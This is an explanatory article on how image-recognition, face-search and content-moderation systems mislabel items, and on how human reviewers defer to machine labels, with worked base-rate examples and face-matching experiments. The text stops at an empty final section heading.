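# Errors in automated image recognition and content moderation, and human deference to machine labels

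## What a machine label is and how it becomes a decision

Image-recognition and content-moderation systems assign labels to pictures, posts, accounts and people. A label can be a category, as when a social network's software marks a photograph as nudity or cameras in some schools pick out a gun. It can also be an identity, as when a police search proposes a name for a face on a security camera. Some labels are wrong, and a wrong label matters once somebody acts on it, for example when police arrest the person it names or a platform permanently closes an account. Many organisations have a person review labels to catch errors before anyone acts on them. That check can fail because the reviewer accepts the label without looking closely, or because the reviewer's judgement has no effect under the procedure.

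### Three kinds of system

A classifier takes an image or a text and gives it a score for each category on a fixed list. It might give a beach photograph 0.83 for nudity, 0.04 for violence and 0.01 for weapons. Developers build a classifier by showing a model many examples that people have sorted, and adjusting the model until its scores agree with how people sorted them. A detector whose only category is "gun" cannot label an umbrella as an umbrella; at best, it gives the umbrella a low score for "gun".

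The Federation of American Scientists' report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how face search works. A neural network (a model with millions of adjustable numbers) turns each face into a representation that should stay much the same when the lighting, the angle or the person's age changes. The system then compares two representations and computes a similarity score. Unlocking a phone takes one such comparison, while a police search compares the submitted face with every face in a gallery, which may hold mugshots, driving-licence photographs or pictures from the internet. The search often returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar faces. If a detective submits a still from a shop camera and asks for the top twenty, the software will return twenty faces even if the person in the still is not in the gallery.

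Hash matching looks for copies of pictures that somebody has already judged. A platform or child-protection organisation decides that an image is prohibited, computes a short code from it (a hash) and stores the code in a hash bank. When a user uploads a picture, the software computes its code and compares it with those in the bank. Exact matching finds only identical files, while similarity matching also finds altered copies. If the code has 256 binary digits, for example, a resized copy might differ from the original in eight of them and an unrelated picture in about half, so an operator might count anything under thirty differences as a match. The software establishes only that two pictures are the same or nearly the same. If somebody has put a harmless family photograph into the bank, the software will find every copy of it and wrongly label each one as prohibited, even though the matching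 has no technical fault.

### Scores, thresholds and flags

A score becomes a flag, a label passed on for review or action, when it crosses a threshold that the operator or the manufacturer has chosen. Suppose a classifier scores five posts for hate speech at 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and only the posts at 0.95 and 0.70 are hate speech. With a threshold of 0.90, the system correctly flags the post at 0.95 but misses the one at 0.70. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 catches both hateful posts but also flags the harmless one at 0.85, which is a false positive. No threshold avoids both kinds of error here, because the scores of the hateful and harmless posts overlap, so the operator can only choose which kind to have more of.

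A well-known dispute over Amazon's face-recognition product, Rekognition, was about where to set this threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested the product on members of Congress, and it matched 28 of them to mugshots of other people. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80%, which suits finding celebrities on social media, when the documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. The ACLU replied that a product is dangerous in itself if it is inaccurate at its default setting and comes with little guidance.

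A percentage score measures similarity or the model's confidence, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that it may not correspond to the true probability that a match is right. A shop guard who sees "92%" on a screen could therefore be wrong to think there is a 92% chance that the customer is the thief.

The severity of the trade-off depends heavily on the pictures. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests commercial face-recognition software, counts misses at a fixed threshold. In one test, the best system searched a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots for the person shown in another mugshot. At a threshold that produced a false match in about one search in 300, it missed the right person about once in 2,000. Misses are more common with poorer images. One system that missed a match once in 500 when it compared mugshots missed about one in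 30 when the query came from a kiosk camera and the gallery held visa photographs. Stills from surveillance cameras are even harder to match, and researchers have no large collection of them with known identities to measure the errors.

Operators also change thresholds as a matter of policy. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would require more confidence before demoting a post (showing it to fewer people). FIRE, a US free-speech group, welcomed this as a remedy for false positives. Other things equal, the change also lets more posts that break the rules keep their full audience.

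Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is the usual measure of how far to believe a flag. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* reported precision for removals of above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the company's own measurements, then, roughly one removal in ten was a mistake. Precision depends on both the system and the base rate, which is the share of all checked items that actually belong to the category. When the category is rare, even an accurate system can raise mostly false flags.

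### From flag to decision

In a typical procedure, the system flags an item, and a first reviewer looks at it and confirms or rejects the label. A decision-maker then removes the post, closes the account or makes the arrest. The affected person can appeal afterwards.

The New York City police protocol, as the Federation of American Scientists describes it, separates these roles. An investigator sends the picture to a specialist unit, the Facial Identification Section, which can refuse poor-quality pictures and reviews the software's matches. The unit sends back a "possible match candidate", which counts only as a lead and does not establish probable cause for an arrest, so the investigator has to find other evidence. The FBI likewise requires that trained examiners evaluate every search and that any lead be corroborated. In some other places, investigating officers reportedly run searches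 themselves without supervision, so the first reviewer and the decision-maker are the same person. The closest a suspect has to an appeal is the criminal case, which may come after months in jail.

On a platform, software can fill several of these roles. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. When a new detection technology still has low confidence, reviewers can make the final decision, and the technology learns from what they decide. A reviewer who wrongly confirms a flag may therefore harm the user and also give the next version of the model a bad example to learn from.

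Meta plans to hand more of its content enforcement to AI. It presents the change in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* as a combination of technology and human judgement. OnMSFT, a small technology-news site, reports that people will still handle complex decisions and appeals.

### Four ways a wrong label prevails

Reviewers sometimes defer to a machine's label, meaning that they accept it without judging the case independently. For example, a moderator may open a photograph of sand dunes flagged as "nudity" and confirm the flag only because the machine applied it. A reviewer who looks carefully can also make the same mistake as the machine, without deferring to it. Face-recognition systems, for instance, tend to fail on pairs of faces that people also find hard. An organisation's records rarely show which of the two happened, since both end in a confirmed flag. Telling them apart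 requires an experiment in which some people judge the same item without seeing the label.

A reviewer may also correct a machine's label without changing the outcome, because the correction never reaches the person who acts on the label. In 2025, police at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County handcuffed a student whose bag of crisps had set off a gun alert, after school security staff had already cancelled the alert. The alert and its cancellation travelled by different routes, so this could have happened even if nobody trusted the machine over their own eyes.

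Some rules give the label priority over other evidence. Suppose an agency instructs its officers to treat a face match as conclusive about a person's nationality. An officer may rightly believe a birth certificate that contradicts the match, but must still act on the match.

Often nobody reviews the label. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company removes millions of posts and accounts every day, most of them automatically. When a user reports a post that the software can analyse, Meta also lets the software decide whether to act, without human review. If the software wrongly labels the post "no violation", the error harms the person who reported it.

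One case can combine several of these failures, as when a hurried moderator confirms a false flag and software rejects the appeal, but the failures need different remedies. Training reviewers to be more sceptical might reduce deference, but it would not help when the principal or the police never see a cancellation, a rule leaves an officer no discretion, or no reviewer opens a removal. Psychologists have studied deference more than the other failures, and their main term for it is automation bias.

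### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own observation. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as when a guard follows a shopper because of an alert, although the shopper plainly isn't the person in the stored picture. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, such as when a moderator overlooks a threat in a post that the classifier scored as harmless.

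The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s airlines had automated a growing part of flying in the hope of reducing human error, and psychologists began to ask whether the automation caused new errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulation in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter using a traditional checklist. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) gave the standard definition: errors of omission and commission that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

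Linda Skitka's group then checked whether people would miss the same events without a machine. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes 80 students who flew eight simulated flights, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

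Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. An aid can improve overall accuracy while also introducing errors that people would rarely make without it.

Researchers disagree about why people defer to machines. Some think people do it to save effort, since reading a message is easier than checking a gauge. Others think people trust the machine too much. Skitka's study gives some support to the effort explanation, because the students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They estimated afterwards that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. But they had seen its mistakes by then, and may have trusted it more at the start. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) give attention the central role in *Complacency and bias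 in human use of automation*, but Jovchevski and colleagues class their review with the overtrust explanation.

Jovchevski and colleagues use the disagreement to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. The bias is weak when a person never consults the contrary evidence available to them, and strong when the person has seen it and follows the machine anyway. Both kinds require that contrary evidence be available. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. On that reading, a moderator who has a few seconds for each post and confirms a false flag may not be showing automation bias, and the fault lies with whoever set the pace.

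The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting or discounting correct advice. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". They attributed disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore the base rate when they set the threshold. They used a third term, "abuse", for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain. Two of the four failures described above, the rule that overrides the officer and the removal that nobody reviews, look more like abuse in this sense than like reviewer bias.

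The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research by more than 100 experts, treats automation bias as a risk that has carried over from cockpits to AI. It finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and reports that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The report adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, and that researchers have little access to data on how people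 use these systems outside the laboratory.

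## Why a human check can leave many errors in place

A reviewer who defers to the machine does little harm when almost every flag is correct. But when a category is rare and most flags are false, deferring only some of the time may still leave thousands of errors in place.

### False flags in a rare category

Suppose a platform scans 10 million images, of which 100 are prohibited. Its detector catches 95% of the prohibited images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 images correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are actually prohibited, is 95 out of about 10,095, or just under 1%.

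This surprises people because the detector errs on only one harmless image in a thousand. Psychologists call the mistake of focusing on that low error rate and forgetting how many harmless images there are the "base-rate fallacy." Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in 2000, in a paper on software that looks for break-ins among a mass of ordinary activity. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), it remains unclear what false-alarm rate would be low enough in that field. For half of the image detector's flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 100,000, a hundredth of its current rate.

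One response is to accept the false flags and have people sort them out. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) takes this approach with software that looks for malicious commands on a computer. The software raised far more false alarms than its developers had expected, but they preferred giving analysts more alerts to review over risking a missed attack. The European Union screens air passengers through their booking records, and officials inspect flagged passengers one by one. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) questions whether these officials could keep up if the false-positive rate exceeded 10%. A false alarm about a passenger also intrudes on an innocent person before anyone has corrected it, whereas one about a command mostly wastes an analyst's time.

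### What deference adds

Suppose the platform in the example sends all its flags to a reviewer. When judging independently, the reviewer confirms 5% of the false flags and 95% of the correct ones. About 500 false flags and 90 correct ones survive the review, so most of the confirmed flags are false even though the reviewer removed 95% of the false ones.

Now suppose the same reviewer defers in 30% of cases and judges the other 70% as carefully as before. Of the 10,000 false flags, 3,000 go through without a real look. The reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of the remaining 7,000, which is another 350, so 3,350 survive. The general formula is:

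surviving false flags = F × (d + (1 − d)e)

F is the number of false flags, d is the deference rate (the share of cases in which the reviewer defers), and e is the share of false flags that the reviewer confirms when judging independently. Replacing F with 95, the number of correct flags, and e with 95% gives the number of correct flags that remain after review.

| Reviewer | False flags confirmed | Correct flags confirmed | Precision after review |
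|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| Defers in 30% of cases | 3,350 | 92 | 2.7% |
| Always defers | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |

When reviewers defer to the machine, they keep some correct flags that they would otherwise have rejected by mistake. In this example, deferring in 30% of cases keeps the correct flags on one or two more prohibited images, but it also leaves wrong flags on 2,850 more harmless ones.

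The formula also helps in choosing a remedy. If training reduces e from 5% to 1% but the reviewer still defers in 30% of cases, 3,070 false flags remain, only slightly fewer than before, because the reviewer still accepts 3,000 of them without looking. Halving the deference rate to 15%, without improving the reviewer's skill, reduces the total to 1,925.

The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally likely to defer on any flag. If they defer mainly on obvious cases, where they would have reached the right answer anyway, deference leaves fewer errors in place. The 30% is only an illustration, and experiments on face matching give a better idea of how often people follow a machine's wrong answer.

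### Searching a large database

A face search has the same problem because it makes so many comparisons. Suppose the police compare a suspect's picture with 10 million stored faces, using a threshold at which two different people match once in a million comparisons. The search will return an average of ten innocent people, whether or not the culprit is in the database. If he is there and the software finds him, he will be one of about eleven candidates.

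The same threshold would be very strict for unlocking a phone, since a stranger would get in about once in a million tries. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, as of March 2026, the best system in NIST's tests missed only one true match in 500 at this threshold when it compared two mugshots at a time. A miss rate for single pairs gives little idea of how many innocent people a search of millions of pictures would return. To keep false matches to one search in 300, as in the NIST test on 1.6 million mugshots described earlier, a system needs a false-match rate of roughly one in 500 million comparisons.

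A reviewer who receives the ten candidates has a hard job because the software picked them out of 10 million people for their resemblance to the person in the picture. If the reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming each one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one innocent person is confirmed. If a witness later picks out the same face, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the software chose that face for its resemblance to the culprit.

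### Two checks that make the same mistakes

The reviewer in the image example wrongly confirms 5% of false flags but may still be careful. Suppose the same reviewer would wrongly condemn only one in a thousand ordinary photographs chosen at random. If the reviewer's errors were unrelated to the detector's, only about ten of the 10,000 false flags would survive review. But the detector has selected the harmless images that most resemble prohibited ones, and those are likely to fool a person too. An organisation that wants to know how good its reviewers are must therefore test them on false flags rather than on ordinary pictures.

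Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected for the same reason. If two reviewers each confirm 5% of the 10,000 false flags and their errors are independent, 500 remain after the first review and 25 after the second. Suppose instead that 9,000 of the flagged pictures are so plainly harmless that no reviewer confirms the flag, while the other 1,000 are so ambiguous that every reviewer confirms half. Each reviewer still confirms 5% of the false flags overall. But the first confirms 500 and the second confirms half of those, so 250 remain instead of 25.

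Face recognition seems to be closer to this second case. One commentator quoted by the Federation of American Scientists thinks that requiring extra confirmation of a match would probably remove most of the risk of discrimination. This would work if people and machines made mistakes on different faces. The Federation replies that people fail to catch many of the machine's errors, and that both do worse on some groups. Researchers have long known that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately. A white examiner may therefore be least able to catch errors about Black suspects, for whom the software also tends to make more false matches.

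An organisation can try to make its checks less alike. In 2021 Apple planned to scan photographs on users' phones for known images of child sexual abuse. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) describes three protections in the plan. Apple would receive no alert until a device had at least thirty matches. A second, secret hash function on Apple's servers would then compare the images again, and an Apple employee would look at them last. If an innocent picture happened to share a code with a prohibited one under the first function, it would be unlikely to do so under the second.

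Even so, the thirty matches may not be independent evidence, since a user may have taken thirty nearly identical photographs. A second hash function doesn't help if a harmless picture was wrongly stored in the hash bank, so the employee is then the only protection. *Bugs in our Pockets* warns that governments could press Apple to lower the threshold or search for other kinds of picture, and concludes that the design was not trustworthy.

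### Too much trust, or too little

The formula treats the deference rate as fixed, but psychologists have reasons to expect it to vary. They expect people to trust a machine too much in some conditions and to get into the habit of dismissing it in others.

Parasuraman and Manzey explain overreliance through attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, they conclude that people monitor automation poorly when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A guard who watches a screen while answering a radio and opening doors would be at risk of this. Parasuraman and Riley add in *Humans and Automation* that the machine's reliability and consistency affect monitoring. If a system almost never fails, its operators have little reason to watch it closely. In an extreme case described in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering,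 and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours underestimate the chance of an error. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that people with a heavy workload often choose to rely on automation they know is imperfect.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge thought that the job of watching over an automated system was often badly conceived. She was writing about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed on to watch for faults. She cited earlier experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She observed that making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose skills they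 no longer use, so the person who has to take over in an emergency may be a beginner again.

Her half-hour limit applies better to somebody who watches a quiet system, such as a guard in front of cameras that rarely raise an alert, than to a moderator with a long queue. Another of her points applies to both. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", asking which of the computer's decisions the monitor should accept if human judgement was inadequate in the first place.

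Research on visual search adds another reason why people miss errors. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

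*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before they said "present". This shift was large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the direction is well established. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the misses to lapses in attention. Its 60 participants searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

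The errors a reviewer is likely to make depend on whether correct or false flags are rarer. On a platform where 90% of flags are correct, the search experiments suggest that the reviewer will tend to miss the few false flags and confirm the machine's label. In the example of the 10 million images, the reviewer sees about 105 false flags for every correct one. The prediction there is that the reviewer will get used to dismissing flags and will dismiss some correct ones too. A deference rate of 30% is therefore less plausible in that queue than in one where the machine is usually right. Bainbridge also expected frequent alarms to cause trouble, and wrote that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators.

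Reviewers can only adapt in this way if they learn how often the machine is wrong. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each trial whether they were right. They also discuss an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces in which the rare-target effect appeared only with such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, the effect reverses, and people begin to count borderline items as belonging to a category as examples of it become rarer. A moderator who rarely sees real nudity and never hears about mistakes might therefore start to confirm flags on swimwear. A police officer who gets one alert a year has hardly any chance to learn from experience that most alerts are false, so there is little reason to expect the officer to develop a habit of dismissing them.

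Both kinds of bias are hard to correct by changing the mix of cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including one that had two people search together. The only attempt that worked inserted bursts of trials with many targets and gave feedback on them, but it also increased false alarms. Bainbridge considered artificially increasing the number of events an operator sees, but warned against adding computer failures because the operator would then stop trusting the system.

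### When deferring is rational

Deference may not be a failing if the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, because accepting every label might then be the reviewer's best way to be right as often as possible. The Federation of American Scientists concedes much of this. It cites work in which current systems recognise faces more accurately than the typical person, and in which adding a weaker human judgement to the machine's sometimes made the result worse.

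However, the comparison between the detector and the reviewer has to concern the flagged images. In the image example, the detector is right about less than 1% of the images it flags, while the reviewer is right about 95% of them. The detector's 99.9% accuracy across all images is not a reason for the reviewer to defer to it, because even a useless detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of all images.

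The argument for deferring becomes much stronger as precision rises. Let p be the precision of the flags and m the share of correct flags that the reviewer wrongly rejects. For each flag, an independent review removes (1 − p)(1 − e) errors on average and introduces p × m new ones. The review reduces the number of errors if:

(1 − p)(1 − e) > p × m

With e and m both at 5%, the two sides are equal when precision is 95%. Among 1,000 flags with 90% precision, the reviewer corrects 95 of the 100 false flags and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones, so the number of errors falls from 100 to 50. With 99% precision, the reviewer corrects nine or ten false flags and wrongly rejects about 50 correct ones, so the number of errors rises from 10 to 50 and deferring produces fewer errors.

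A reviewer can still improve on a very good machine by using evidence that the machine lacks. An officer can find out whether a suspect was in another city on the day of the crime, which comparing faces can't reveal. A moderator may know that a slur in a post is a quotation. Such evidence lowers both e and m, and it also makes the reviewer's errors less like the machine's. The reviewer needs time to consult the evidence and the authority to act on it. Checking also adds work. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer too.

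Even when it is sensible for a reviewer to defer, doing so can mislead people who later rely on the review. Suppose a moderator accepts a 99% reliable label without looking, and an appeals officer then reads that "a human reviewer confirmed the violation". The officer may think there are two pieces of evidence when there is only one. If an organisation decides that its reviewers should defer, it would be more honest to record the decision as the machine's. The organisation would also need another way to notice when the machine stops being reliable. According to lecture slides published by NASA, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and making the system's workings more visible to the operator is one way to reduce those problems.

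### Who bears the remaining errors

Counting errors treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose a false confirmation closes a person's account, while a wrong rejection leaves up a post that breaks a minor rule. An organisation might then treat a false confirmation as w times as bad as a wrong rejection, which multiplies the left-hand side of the inequality above by w. At a precision of 99%, with the same reviewer as before, the check becomes worthwhile once w exceeds about 5. With images of child abuse, a wrong rejection may leave a child in danger, while a false confirmation may bring the police to an innocent family. People can reasonably disagree about w in such cases, and measuring the detector more precisely won't settle the disagreement.

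The errors may also fall mostly on one group. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the ten best systems in NIST's tests falsely matched West Africans, on average, about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans, and women 4.6 times as often as men. These ratios are uncertain, partly because cameras differ between countries and some photographs are labeled with the wrong name. The chief scientist of one face-recognition company estimates that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5.

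Human review could widen the relative gap between groups. Suppose one group receives 100 false flags and another receives 2,300, and reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the first group's flags and 10% of the second's. Then 5 errors remain in the first group and 230 in the second, so the ratio between them grows from 23 to 46. A platform or police force could report the same average accuracy if those 235 errors were spread evenly across everyone, but the risk to a person in the second group would be very different.

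Better technology may not reduce the number of people affected either. The Federation points out that organisations tend to use a system more widely as it becomes more accurate. If a detector's false-positive rate falls by a factor of ten but the platform scans a hundred times as many harmless images, reviewers will receive ten times as many false flags.

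## Experiments on face matching with machine advice

The 30% deference rate in the worked examples was only an illustration. Face-matching experiments can measure deference, because the experimenters know who is in each picture and can deliberately supply wrong labels. The measurements need a baseline, because people make many mistakes about unfamiliar faces even without advice.

### Matching strangers without advice

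In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked passport officers to check people standing in front of them against photo-ID cards. The officers accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs, which showed someone else. They were no more accurate than students, and more experienced officers did no better than newer ones.

Face matching is harder when people have to search a list of candidates. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) built a test from real Australian passport photographs and the software that the passport office used to look for fraud. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant, which for adults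 was nearly ten years old on average. Participants had to say whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which one. In the first experiment, 36 students with no time limit on each list got 45% of the lists right for adult applicants and 39% for children.

The second experiment allowed 18 seconds per list and compared three groups. The 48 untrained people got 47.6% right, and 24 passport staff who checked such lists in their daily work got 48.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no frauds. Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They picked fewer wrong faces than the others but missed the applicant just as often. The experiment can't show whether training or talent made the difference, because it included so few examiners and didn't measure how good they were before they started the job.

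The age of the photographs explains part of the difficulty, but it can't explain the mistakes on lists that didn't contain the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those mistakes to the size of the search. In an earlier test with ten faces chosen by hand, people made errors on about 30% of trials. Software that can pick from a million faces finds much closer look-alikes. This may also be why participants were slightly more accurate on applicants who weren't white (52% against 48%), the opposite of the usual finding. Most Australian passport holders are white, so the software had fewer close look-alikes to choose from for other applicants.

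In a benchmark test, the same software put the right person among its top eight about 90% of the time. White and colleagues conclude that the whole system, including the person who reads the list, could be half as accurate as such benchmarks suggest.

### The order of the list

The software usually ranks its candidates, and the ranking may affect which one people choose. Ordinary casework can't show whether it does, because the top candidate is often the most similar one, and an examiner who picks it may be judging well. To avoid this problem, Itiel Dror and colleagues ran unknown fingerprints through an automated search system in a 2012 study, shuffled the results and gave the lists to fingerprint examiners. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, report that the examiners spent longer on whichever print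 was listed first and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

The ranking can also lead to misses. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes examiners accepting more wrong prints at the top of such lists and dismissing more true matches further down. Dror's participants were working experts, so this is some of the best evidence that expertise doesn't protect people from being swayed by a machine's suggestion. However, it concerns fingerprints, and nobody has shown that the effect is equally large for faces.

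### A verdict on one pair of faces

At an airport e-gate, a machine compares a traveller with their passport photograph and shows the result to a human supervisor, who may be watching up to seven gates. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated the supervisor's task in three experiments, each with 30 students. Each student saw 210 pairs of photographs, 195 of the same person and 15 of two different people. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60% of the labels were right, 20% were wrong and 20% were "unresolved". The "unresolved" pairs provided a baseline.

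In the first experiment, the researchers told the students to ignore the labels, but the students got 81% of the same-person pairs right when the label was correct and 72% when it was wrong. For pairs of different people, they got 69% and 61% right.

In the second experiment, the researchers told the students that most labels were right and asked them to check each pair carefully. The labels had about twice the effect they had in the first experiment. Accuracy fell from 85% to 66% on same-person pairs, and from 70% to 48% on pairs of different people. At a border, a wrong "same" label would mean that the gate had accepted an impostor, and the students caught fewer than half of these errors.

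The third experiment gave the students a reason to trust the labels. No label was wrong in the first two thirds of the task, and in the first third the students also learned after each answer whether they were right. When wrong labels appeared in the last third, they lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points on same-person pairs and by 39 on pairs of different people. The second figure is less reliable because it rests on 30 judgements, as each student saw only one pair of different people with a wrong label in that part. Accuracy on wrongly labelled pairs was clearly lower than in the first experiment, but the instructions differed too. The second experiment is a fairer comparison, and the difference from it could be due to chance. A good record plausibly makes people less watchful, but this experiment, with 30 students, doesn't establish that.

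### Looking less carefully, or needing less evidence

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces. Another possibility is that people looked just as carefully but needed less resemblance before they said "same". Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, can separate the two. It assumes that every pair gives the viewer some impression of similarity and that the viewer answers "same" when this impression passes a personal cut-off, the criterion. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that a viewer calls "same", and F the share of different-person pairs that the viewer wrongly calls "same". Then:

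d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination, d′, measures how well the viewer tells the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion, c, is higher when the viewer requires more resemblance to call a pair a match.

Suppose a viewer answers "same" for 70% of same-person pairs and 20% of different-person pairs, which gives a d′ of 1.37. If a "same" label raises these shares to 80% and 30%, d′ is still 1.37 and only the criterion has moved. If the label instead distracts the viewer, the shares might become 60% and 30%, and d′ would fall to 0.78.

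Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used this method on 376 paid volunteers in Maryland, leaving out 33 who gave wrong answers about pairs of celebrities. The volunteers worked through a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs and rated each on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. One group saw no labels. The others saw a "same" or "different" label on every pair, supposedly from a computer or another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw "same" and half saw "different", so the labels contained no information.

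The table compares the results with those of Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, regrouped by label wording. The d′ values for that experiment are rough because they come from its average percentages.

| Experiment | Label | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, second experiment | "Same" | 85% | 52% | 0.99 |
| | "Unresolved" | 74% | 31% | 1.14 |
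| | "Different" | 66% | 30% | 0.94 |
| Howard and colleagues | "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| | None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| | "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

In Howard and colleagues' experiment, a "same" label produced more correct matches and more false ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The criterion was 0.05 with a "same" label and 0.27 with a "different" label, and the margins of error did not overlap, but those for d′, a measure of discrimination, did. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels biased people's decisions without making them worse at telling faces apart. A small loss of discrimination remains possible, since d′ was lowest with the "same" label. But another measure of discrimination, which uses the whole rating scale, varied by less than 0.02 between conditions, so a large loss is unlikely.

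The average rating moved by a modest 0.39 of a step along the response scale. The full step mentioned in the paper's abstract describes the shift around the middle of the scale.

Fysh and Bindemann's results fit the same account. Discrimination was about equal under the two kinds of label, but the criterion shifted by about 0.6, nearly three times as much as in Howard and colleagues' experiment. The shift may have been larger because Fysh and Bindemann's students had heard that most labels were right.

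Asking reviewers to look longer should help if labels distract them, but may not if labels move their criterion. A reviewer can then study two faces at length and still accept a weaker resemblance than they would have accepted alone. Howard and colleagues' volunteers had no time limit, and the labels still swayed them. Moving the criterion can be rational, because a reviewer should need somewhat less resemblance to agree when a reliable system labels a pair "same". The volunteers mistakenly treated random labels as evidence, but they had no way of knowing that the labels were random.

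### An estimate of the deference rate

These experiments also allow an estimate of d, the deference rate in the earlier formula for surviving false flags. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students wrongly called 31% of different-person pairs "same" when the label was "unresolved" and 52% when it was "same". That is what would happen if they deferred in some cases and judged the rest as usual, with:

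d = (0.52 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.30

The illustrative 30% is therefore realistic for people who have heard that the labels are mostly right. The same calculation gives about 3% for the first experiment, in which students tried to ignore the labels, and about 7% for Howard and colleagues' volunteers. These figures are equivalent rates of complete deference, since a person whose criterion has moved doesn't defer completely on some pairs and ignore the label on others. The range from 3% to 30% shows how much deference depends on what people believe about the machine and how they were told to use its answers.

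### Doing worse than the system alone

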